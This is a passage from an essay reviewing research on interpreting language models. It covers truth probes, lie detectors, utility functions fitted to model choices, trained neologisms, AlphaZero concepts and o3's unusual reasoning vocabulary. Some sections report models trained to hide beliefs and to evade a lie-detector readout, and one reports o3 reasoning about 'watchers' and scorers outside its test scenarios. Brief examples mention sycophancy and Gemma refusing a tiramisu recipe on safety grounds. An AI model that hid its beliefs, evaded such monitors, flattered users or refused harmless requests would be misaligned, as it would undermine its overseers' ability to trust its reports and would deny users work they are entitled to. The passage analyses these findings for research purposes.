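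*Uniformity* requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This criterion depends on what the researcher needs, because a probe tested on settled facts can show what the model takes to be true about an open question only if the model represents both in the same way. Uniformity excludes a model that tracks truth through many unrelated markers, though Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They expect that better tools could make a representation that now looks piecemeal count as uniform.

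The last criterion, *use*, requires the model's output to depend on the representation. In one example, the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This criterion excludes information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the output, so it comes closest to testing for an operative standard. The researcher still needs to know the model's goal, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and the same change could affect their answers in opposite ways.

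Accuracy and coherence correspond to the two parts of charity, agreement about the world and consistency, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite Davidson and Lewis in support of both. Like Davidson's interpreter, they would begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave harder ones such as monetary policy for later. Unlike Lewis, they don't ask whether the model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, for the practical reason that it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the internet. A model trained mainly on false text could therefore reason well from its evidence and still fail the accuracy test. They accept that reasonableness may be the better criterion for models trained on specially chosen data.

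### Whether truth probes generalise

Recent experiments bear mainly on uniformity and use. The most favourable result comes from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found that probes trained on simple statements generalise well to logical transformations of those statements and to question answering.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made the tasks harder step by step. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers it scored close to 0 on negated sentences, so it almost always ranked false ones above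 true ones. A probe that ignored the "not" and tracked only whether the city is in the country would produce the same scores. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

Probes transferred less well to statements that required counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. The activations therefore carried information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Probes also failed to transfer from arithmetic with two operations to arithmetic with three. Asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction too, and for simple facts the new direction was almost unrelated to the old one. All four models in the study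 were small, with two to nine billion parameters, so truth directions may be more uniform in larger models.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. But they scored only about 0.55, little better than guessing, on sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. To label these cases, Ying and colleagues compared each answer with the one the model had given before the user gave an opinion, so what counted as a lie didn't depend on whether they agreed with the first answer.

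Part of the gap seems to come from post-training. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training, but 0.62 in the chatbot version. The grading standard may therefore have changed how the model represents truth, as well as its outputs.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these kinds of statement together, it did well on all of them. The general direction it found looks like the uniform marker researchers wanted, but pushing a smaller model's activations along that direction while it answered factual questions weakened its preference for right answers over wrong ones. Pushing along most directions specific to one subject slightly strengthened that preference. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so,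 a probe could monitor truth across many subjects without finding any single standard that the model applies.

### From truth probes to lie detectors

A lie detector has to find a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, so testers need examples in which they know both. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This rule combines the observer's standard of correctness with the model's own behaviour. It could still mislabel replies as lies when a model takes on a role and temporarily believes what the role requires.

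Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four lie detectors in *Did you lie?* Two were probes, one used the probabilities the model gave to its answers to follow-up questions, and one was another language model that read the chain of thought. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something that their chains of thought revealed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. The three detectors that didn't read the chain of thoughtscored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The detector that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there.

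Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may still help as one tool among several. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends combining its readout of a model's knowledge with other checks, and reports that a model can be trained to evade the readout.

### Telling a mistake from a different standard

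Suppose a probe that has done well on settled facts classifies "People use only a tenth of their brains" as true. The model may represent this false claim as true, or the probe may have found a marker of what people commonly say, which coincides with truth on settled facts but not here. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Ying and colleagues' experiment includes fictional statements, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and counts them as true. A direction that groups that statement with facts about the boiling point of water might mark agreement with familiar texts.

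To find out whether the marker represents truth or common opinion, a tester needs cases where the two differ, because both hypotheses predict the same readings for settled facts. She could give the model a story in which most people in a town think a bridge is safe, but an engineer has just found a serious crack. The marker should then indicate that "The bridge is safe" is false if it represents truth, or true if it represents common opinion. She could also ask the model for a route for a heavy lorry, alter the marker and see whether the route changes. If the marker matches the engineer's finding and altering it changes the route, the reading about brains is probably a mistake, which the training text would explain.

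Like the principle of humanity, this test assumes that the model responds to evidence in a way we can understand. If the model tracked truth but gave no weight to what engineers say, its marker of truth would look like a marker of common opinion.

Cooney and colleagues ran a test of this kind on beliefs they had trained into models. They trained some models to treat every user as a woman, whatever the user wrote. When a user asked one of them to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms and gave the user's sex as the reason in its chain of thought. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The belief has no basis in the evidence, but it affects the model's work on tasks outside that training, which a conditioned reply to one question would not do.

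They also point out that this way of verifying beliefs is circular. Showing that a model believes what it denies already requires detecting a lie, so testers can build examples only from beliefs that show up somewhere, such as in a translation or a chain of thought. A detector that works on those examples might still miss beliefs that testers have found no way to elicit.

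## Inferring what a model wants from what it chooses

A marker of truth, even if researchers found one, would not show what a model wants. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and some AI researchers now do the same with language models. But a choice depends on both what the chooser wants and how well it pursues those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the two can't be distinguished by observing behaviour alone.

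### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind a machine that watches people in order to help them, but their argument applies to any agent. A *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. So

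p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

Suppose a chatbot can either guess a birthday or abstain, and it guesses. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

| Planner | Reward for guessing | Reward for abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | guess |
| Perverse: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | guess |
| Indifferent: guesses whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | guess |

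On the first account, the chatbot wants to guess. On the second, it would rather abstain but always does the opposite of what it wants, and on the third, it wants nothing. Most people would probably find it more natural to think that the chatbot wants to give true answers and overestimates how much it knows, and this fourth account also fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy.

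### More observation and simpler explanations

More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose we learn that the chatbot abstains when a mistake loses nine points. All three accounts still fit, because the rational account gives abstaining a reward of 1 in that situation, the perverse account gives it −1, and the indifferent planner simply abstains there.

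A machine that acted on the wrong account could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward, and argue that this doesn't help either:

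1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code. Any pair that fits the policy therefore contains nearly everything needed to produce it, and can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce each of the pairs in the table. For the rational one, they give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as possible.
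3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little code. So whatever the agent really wants, the hypothesis that it wants the exact opposite is about as simple.
4. The account that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how much stronger.

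The first three steps assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly, since the reasonable account could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture, which is plausible for people but less so for some AI systems. A chess program may divide naturally into a score for positions and a search for moves that lead to high scores, and that description could be as short as any other. A preference for simplicity would then not count against that description, but it would still give no grounds for choosing between it and its mirror image.

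### Normative assumptions

The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If guessing is worth one unit more than abstaining, the chatbot will guess e/(e + 1), or about 73%, of the time, so an observer who sees it guess at that rate can infer the difference of one unit. The assumption excludes the perverse and indifferent planners before the observer has seen any evidence.

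Inferring what someone wants from what they choose can be misleading. Someone who keeps losing at chess by falling into the same trap would seem to want to lose, and people who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert would seem to like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people usually avoid such conclusions about one another because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principle of charity was an assumption of this kind.

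Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. The comparison is a little misleading, because what an agent wants is a question of fact, and the observer needn't approve of it. She does need a standard of rationality, though, to say how far the agent departs from it.

### Whether the internals show which part is the planner

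The theorem concerns behaviour, but researchers can also look inside an AI system. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility with an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his manner, that he has the tens.

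Her code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 0.5, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 0.5. Reading the code can tell us whether she wants to win or to lose, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, only if a variable named "chance of winning" really stands for that.

A neural network has no variable names, so a researcher would have to experiment. She could change Alice's cards while keeping Bob's behaviour the same, find an internal state that changes with them, and then alter that state to see whether the decision changes. This would distinguish the two programs and rule out a network that had stored a decision for every hand without estimating anything. Access to internals therefore removes much of the uncertainty that behaviour leaves.

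Suppose the researcher finds a state in Alice that rises with the strength of her cards and makes her call when it is high. The natural label for it is "chance of winning", which implies that Alice wants money. But "chance of losing" would fit the same mechanism if Alice wanted to lose and had the ranking of poker hands upside down, just as the earlier network could be described as adding or multiplying. To choose the first label, the researcher has to assume that Alice is mostly right about cards.

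It can also be unclear which parts of a system are the reward and which are the planner. If a chess program assigns nine points to a queen, those points could be part of its goal or an estimate of how much a queen helps it win, and the code would be the same in both cases. In a neural network, several mechanistic explanations may fit equally well, so there may be several places to draw the line between reward and planner.

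The causal explanation doesn't need this extra assumption. "The network called because this state was high" is true under either label, and both labels predict the same decisions. But they differ on whether the call was a mistake and on what would count as helping Alice, so the observer needs the assumption to say what the system wants.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer preferences from the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the options in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

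They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula assumes a planner that takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. A planner that took the lower one, with every utility reversed, would fit the choices equally well.

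The fit improved with scale. Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

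Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The rankings in GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages about software, so the rankings weren't simply a product of wording.

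Even so, coherence is weaker evidence of values than it may seem, because any stable ranking avoids cycles, including alphabetical order. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to those answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce quite different utility functions depending on whom it is playing, and the utilities fitted to its ordinary answers may also describe a character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

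### Option order, neutral answers and mixed rankings

When a choice was close, GPT-4o often picked "A" whatever the order of the options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose, because utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also cancel a bias towards one position that had nothing to do with indifference, so the better fit doesn't show that the models are indifferent.

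Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count the same habit of always picking "A" as incoherence. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models with strong position biases weakened this only slightly, to −0.60, although a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. On tasks from paid occupations, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they think a model whose choices go in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. In the other study, a model that always picks "A" counts as indifferent, because the two groups of researchers make different assumptions about its planner.

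Forcing a choice can also create a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, replied to the finding about the value of lives. When they gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it valued lives equally, and the hierarchy appeared only when it had to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in questions about their preferences, and the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. These answers give no ranking, though they don't prove indifference, since "depends" can be a considered answer to a moral question.

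A more recent objection is that one model may have several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a consequence of the standard utility models. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models violated this rule more than noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The result is compatible with a low rate of such cycles, because a model that chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, breaks the rule without forming a cycle.

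Voting theory offers an explanation for circular preferences. Suppose a model answers according to one of three rankings, chosen at random each time: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They suggest that the rankings reflect the conflicting values of the people who wrote the training text and gave feedback, but they claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

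Their own results give a reason to doubt that the rankings are always values. It took about three rankings to account for the answers DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B gave when asked which of two American cities has more people. That question has a right answer, so the extra rankings look more like different ways of getting it wrong than different values. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks, including the moral dilemmas.

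### A goal or a regularity

A language model almost inevitably has a utility function for a single menu of options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with one token, the rule that selects the token is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, with the network's scores for "A" and "B" as the utilities. The substantive question is whether these utilities stay consistent across different menus and ignore irrelevant features. The same paper reports training an open-source model to have a particular attitude to risk and then recovering that attitude from its answers to choices it had never seen. The method can therefore find a utility function that someone has trained into a model, but a good fit in other cases doesn't show that the model is pursuing anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*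 (2026) accordingly recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system.

If the fitted utilities described goals, we would expect them to affect what a model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition, and told them that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

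The models could do better work, since telling them directly to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they responded to some kinds of consequences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate the models.

This conclusion also relies on the normative assumption that a system will work harder for something it wants. A model might want the outcome but not believe in the sponsor, or might not connect the quality of its essay with winning. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models. Their result undermines the inference from a coherent ranking to a goal, but it doesn't prove that language models lack goals.

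Wang and colleagues have better evidence of something that guides action, because their models had to do the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when the outputs were the same length. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. It is hard to explain as a wish to please users, who often want AI to do their tedious work. But the researchers had no models from before post-training to compare with, so they couldn't tell which stage of training produced the tendency.

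On this evidence, a utility function fitted to a language model's answers describes a regularity that an observer finds by applying a model of rational choice. The regularity is real, since it predicts new answers and, in some models, holds when the questions are translated. It explains a particular answer as brittleness explains why a pane broke, by showing that the answer belongs to a pattern. An interpretationist might call that a preference. To call it a goal that the model follows, one would want to find the internal state behind the ranking and show that altering it changes the model's work as well as its answers. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step by training probes to predict the fitted utilities from the activations, and the probes are more accurate in larger models. But the activations of a network about to answer "A" would carry this information whether or not the network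 wanted anything.

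## Concepts and words that people do not share with the model

Researchers who look inside a network for truth, preferences or addition have a word for what they hope to find. But a network may use distinctions that no human word picks out. An explanation in ordinary vocabulary would miss them or replace them with the nearest human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should therefore invent words, some for human concepts they want to teach to a model and others for concepts that only the model has.

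### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. For example, when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised top players, and it went on to win that game. They suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern in the position that people had not thought of and still can't describe. The move alone doesn't establish this, because a program can also find a surprising move by calculating further ahead than people can.

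Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single unit in a network whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the model's concept its own name, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied.

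One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in existing words can express any new concept. "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" concedes that this may be possible, but replies that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the title makes. If a description would do, we can understand the concept in our existing vocabulary, only more slowly.

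They also reject the view that a complete map of a network's circuits would be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works. The comparison is a little unfair to people who think that knowing the causes is enough, because a wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not everything the connections do. Nanda and colleagues had every weight of their modular addition network.

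### Training a word into a frozen model

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network computes with. To add a word, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They add a token to the vocabulary and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word.
2. They take a set of questions, add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and pair each question with one answer that has the desired property and one that lacks it.
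3. They adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the desired answers more probable.

In symbols, they look for the embedding e that minimises the average of

L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is the question with the new word in it, y⁺ is the desired answer, y⁻ is the other answer, and the loss L falls as the model comes to favour y⁺. All the other parameters stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. The word can't give the network an ability it lacked. It can only trigger something the network could already do.

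Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used this method to study what Gemma, a small open model from Google, counts as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the best and worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers written to be "extremely" good in the new sense, and 3.2 to answers written to be "extremely not" good. In one of the latter, Gemma cited safety as its reason for refusing to give a tiramisu recipe. The word therefore captured something of how Gemma grades. The scores don't show whether Gemma applies the same standard when it writes an ordinary answer, and a model's judgments may not match its process, as when Claude's account of how it adds differed from how it added.

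### "Give me a lack answer"

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes training a new word for a later model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, that was meant to elicit one-sentence answers. The model's usual answers to the questions averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers averaged 1.2. Adding the word to the request closed 98% of that gap.

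They then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word. Gemma made up an Ancient Greek origin for it, said it meant "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "negation", "denial", "un-", "without", "not", "zero" and "void". None of these means "short". But when the researchers removed the trained word and asked the original model for "a lack answer", its answers fell to 15.8 sentences on average. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma gave the recipe as "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

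The word "lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that the researchers had not trained. The median length of its answers fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

This was an informal test of one word on two models from the same company, so similar training may explain the transfer. The researchers also report no test with people. Someone who heard "give me a lack answer" might well take it as a request for a meagre one. If so, people can also understand "lack" as a word for brevity, though an odd one.

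### Testing the synonyms

A model's explanation of its own word could be pure invention, as the Greek etymology was. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues therefore tested each synonym by putting it in place of the trained word and measuring how much of the effect remained:

(result with the synonym − usual result) / (result in the training answers − usual result)

For instance, "statement" brought Gemma's answers down to 7.0 sentences. That is a drop of 35.9 out of a possible 41.7, or 86%. They ran this test on the words for seven simple properties, and the synonyms that Gemma offered varied widely:

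| Property trained into the word | Synonym from Gemma | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | statement | 86% |
| One sentence | record | 0% |
| Refusal | nonfunctional | 44% |
| Flattery | unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | tiny | 24% |
| Long answers | detailed | −6% |

Going by ordinary meaning, an observer would have picked "detailed" as the best of these synonyms, but it made answers slightly shorter. "Tiny" has no obvious connection with being wrong, but it made Gemma's answers somewhat worse. Even the best synonym for each word closed only 39% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the trained words, so most synonyms are poor substitutes.

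Longer descriptions did much better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of responses it describes, and had Gemini summarise the replies as an instruction in English. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. For the one-sentence word, the instruction was simply to write "a single, complete sentence", and it worked as well as the word itself.

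That result favours translating into our own terms, but the test made translation easy. A language model had written the training answers from English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so every property already had an English description. A harder case was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer, a property for which people have no concept. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when it contained the trained word. People can use that word to get the answers they want, but they don't learn from using it what the answers have in common.

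### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. They used chess, where it is easier to check who is right. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. The researchers searched its network for concepts that guide whole plans and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

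AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, using its network to evaluate them. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines that it had also considered. They looked for a direction v in the activations such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the sign.) Among the directions that fit, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero. No human label enters this calculation.

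Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because a choice that divides two strong versions is likely to be difficult. They then checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

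The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and from the same number of patterns in games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Together, the teaching and novelty filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The novelty test compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it can't prove that no person has had the idea.

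### Teaching the grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation unaided. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described a concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

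| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but it worked here because the pawn's advance had weakened the defence of Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none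 of its four puzzles at first and two of four new ones afterwards. The same grandmaster described an idea from another of its puzzles as useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because four people is a small sample and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Teaching some players with unrelated AlphaZero positions would test this. The researchers made this comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones, but not with people.

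If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned a standard that nobody could state for them. Schut and colleagues have difficulty saying what the puzzles for a concept have in common, and the closest they come to describing one is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The scoring was also unusual in that it graded people by AlphaZero's operative standard, its preference among moves. The grandmasters had good reason to accept this, because the rules and the definition of winning are the same for them and AlphaZero. They could therefore see that an odd-looking plan was good, whereas someone studying a language model's odd words usually has no comparable way to judge them.

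### o3's vocabulary

o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, uses some English words in its chain of thought far more often than people do. Schoen and colleagues compared its reasoning with ordinary web text and found extreme outliers such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow". On a set of difficult science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. Sometimes these words appear together in strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

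A follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), examined words that are harder to spot because they look normal in a sentence. The researchers studied o3 in five test scenarios at successive points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They recorded how often it wrote "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and whether each use referred to something in the scenario or to a system outside it that might be observing or scoring the model. These words were rare early in training but became more common later, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

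So the meaning of "watchers" was not stable during training, although the word had a fairly clear use by the end. It is also unclear how much of the change was in the word's meaning. A watcher is somebody who watches, and if o3 wrote more about being observed, it would use the word for observers more often without giving it a new meaning. "Aggregator" is a better example of a shift in meaning, since few English speakers would use it for whatever scores their work.

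OpenAI does not document a settled meaning for "illusions", or a shift in its meaning. It lists the word, along with "disclaim" and "overshadows", as typical of degenerate reasoning. One published excerpt contains the phrase "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)". The word there could mean that the reward is deceptive or that the scenario is fake, or it could mean nothing.

"Redwood" is easier to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its evaluations to organisations such as Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI comments that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Some English speakers use "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner in the same way. In the five scenarios, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied, but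 most had some connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

### A dialect, a residue or filler

One explanation for this vocabulary is that o3 developed a dialect, in which unusual words have meanings that a patient reader could learn. The uses of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood" follow a pattern, which supports this explanation. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find the first two, as one would expect if ordinary words had acquired special uses. The sentences around these words are still recognisably English, so the dialect would be more like the jargon that groups of people often invent than a new language.

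Another possibility is that the vocabulary is left over from training. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning close to ordinary usage, so it can drift without becoming more useful. Different stages of training may also affect the vocabulary differently. The excerpts OpenAI published, which come from before o3's safety training, are clumsy (one includes the concern that somebody can "inspect vantage of conversation") but not repetitive. If the same is true of the other transcripts from before safety training, the repeated strings came mainly from the later training, and the special uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" came mainly from the earlier reinforcement learning.

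A residue can also come from the human text on which a model first trained. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers penalised long reasoning, writes in an increasingly clipped style as it works through a problem. In one puzzle it shortened "Dog", which takes one token, to "Dg", which takes two. A whole passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 with the words written out. If the model had developed the shorthand to save tokens, the passage should have been shorter in tokens. The shorthand looks more like an imitation of people's hurried notes, which use fewer letters but not fewer tokens.

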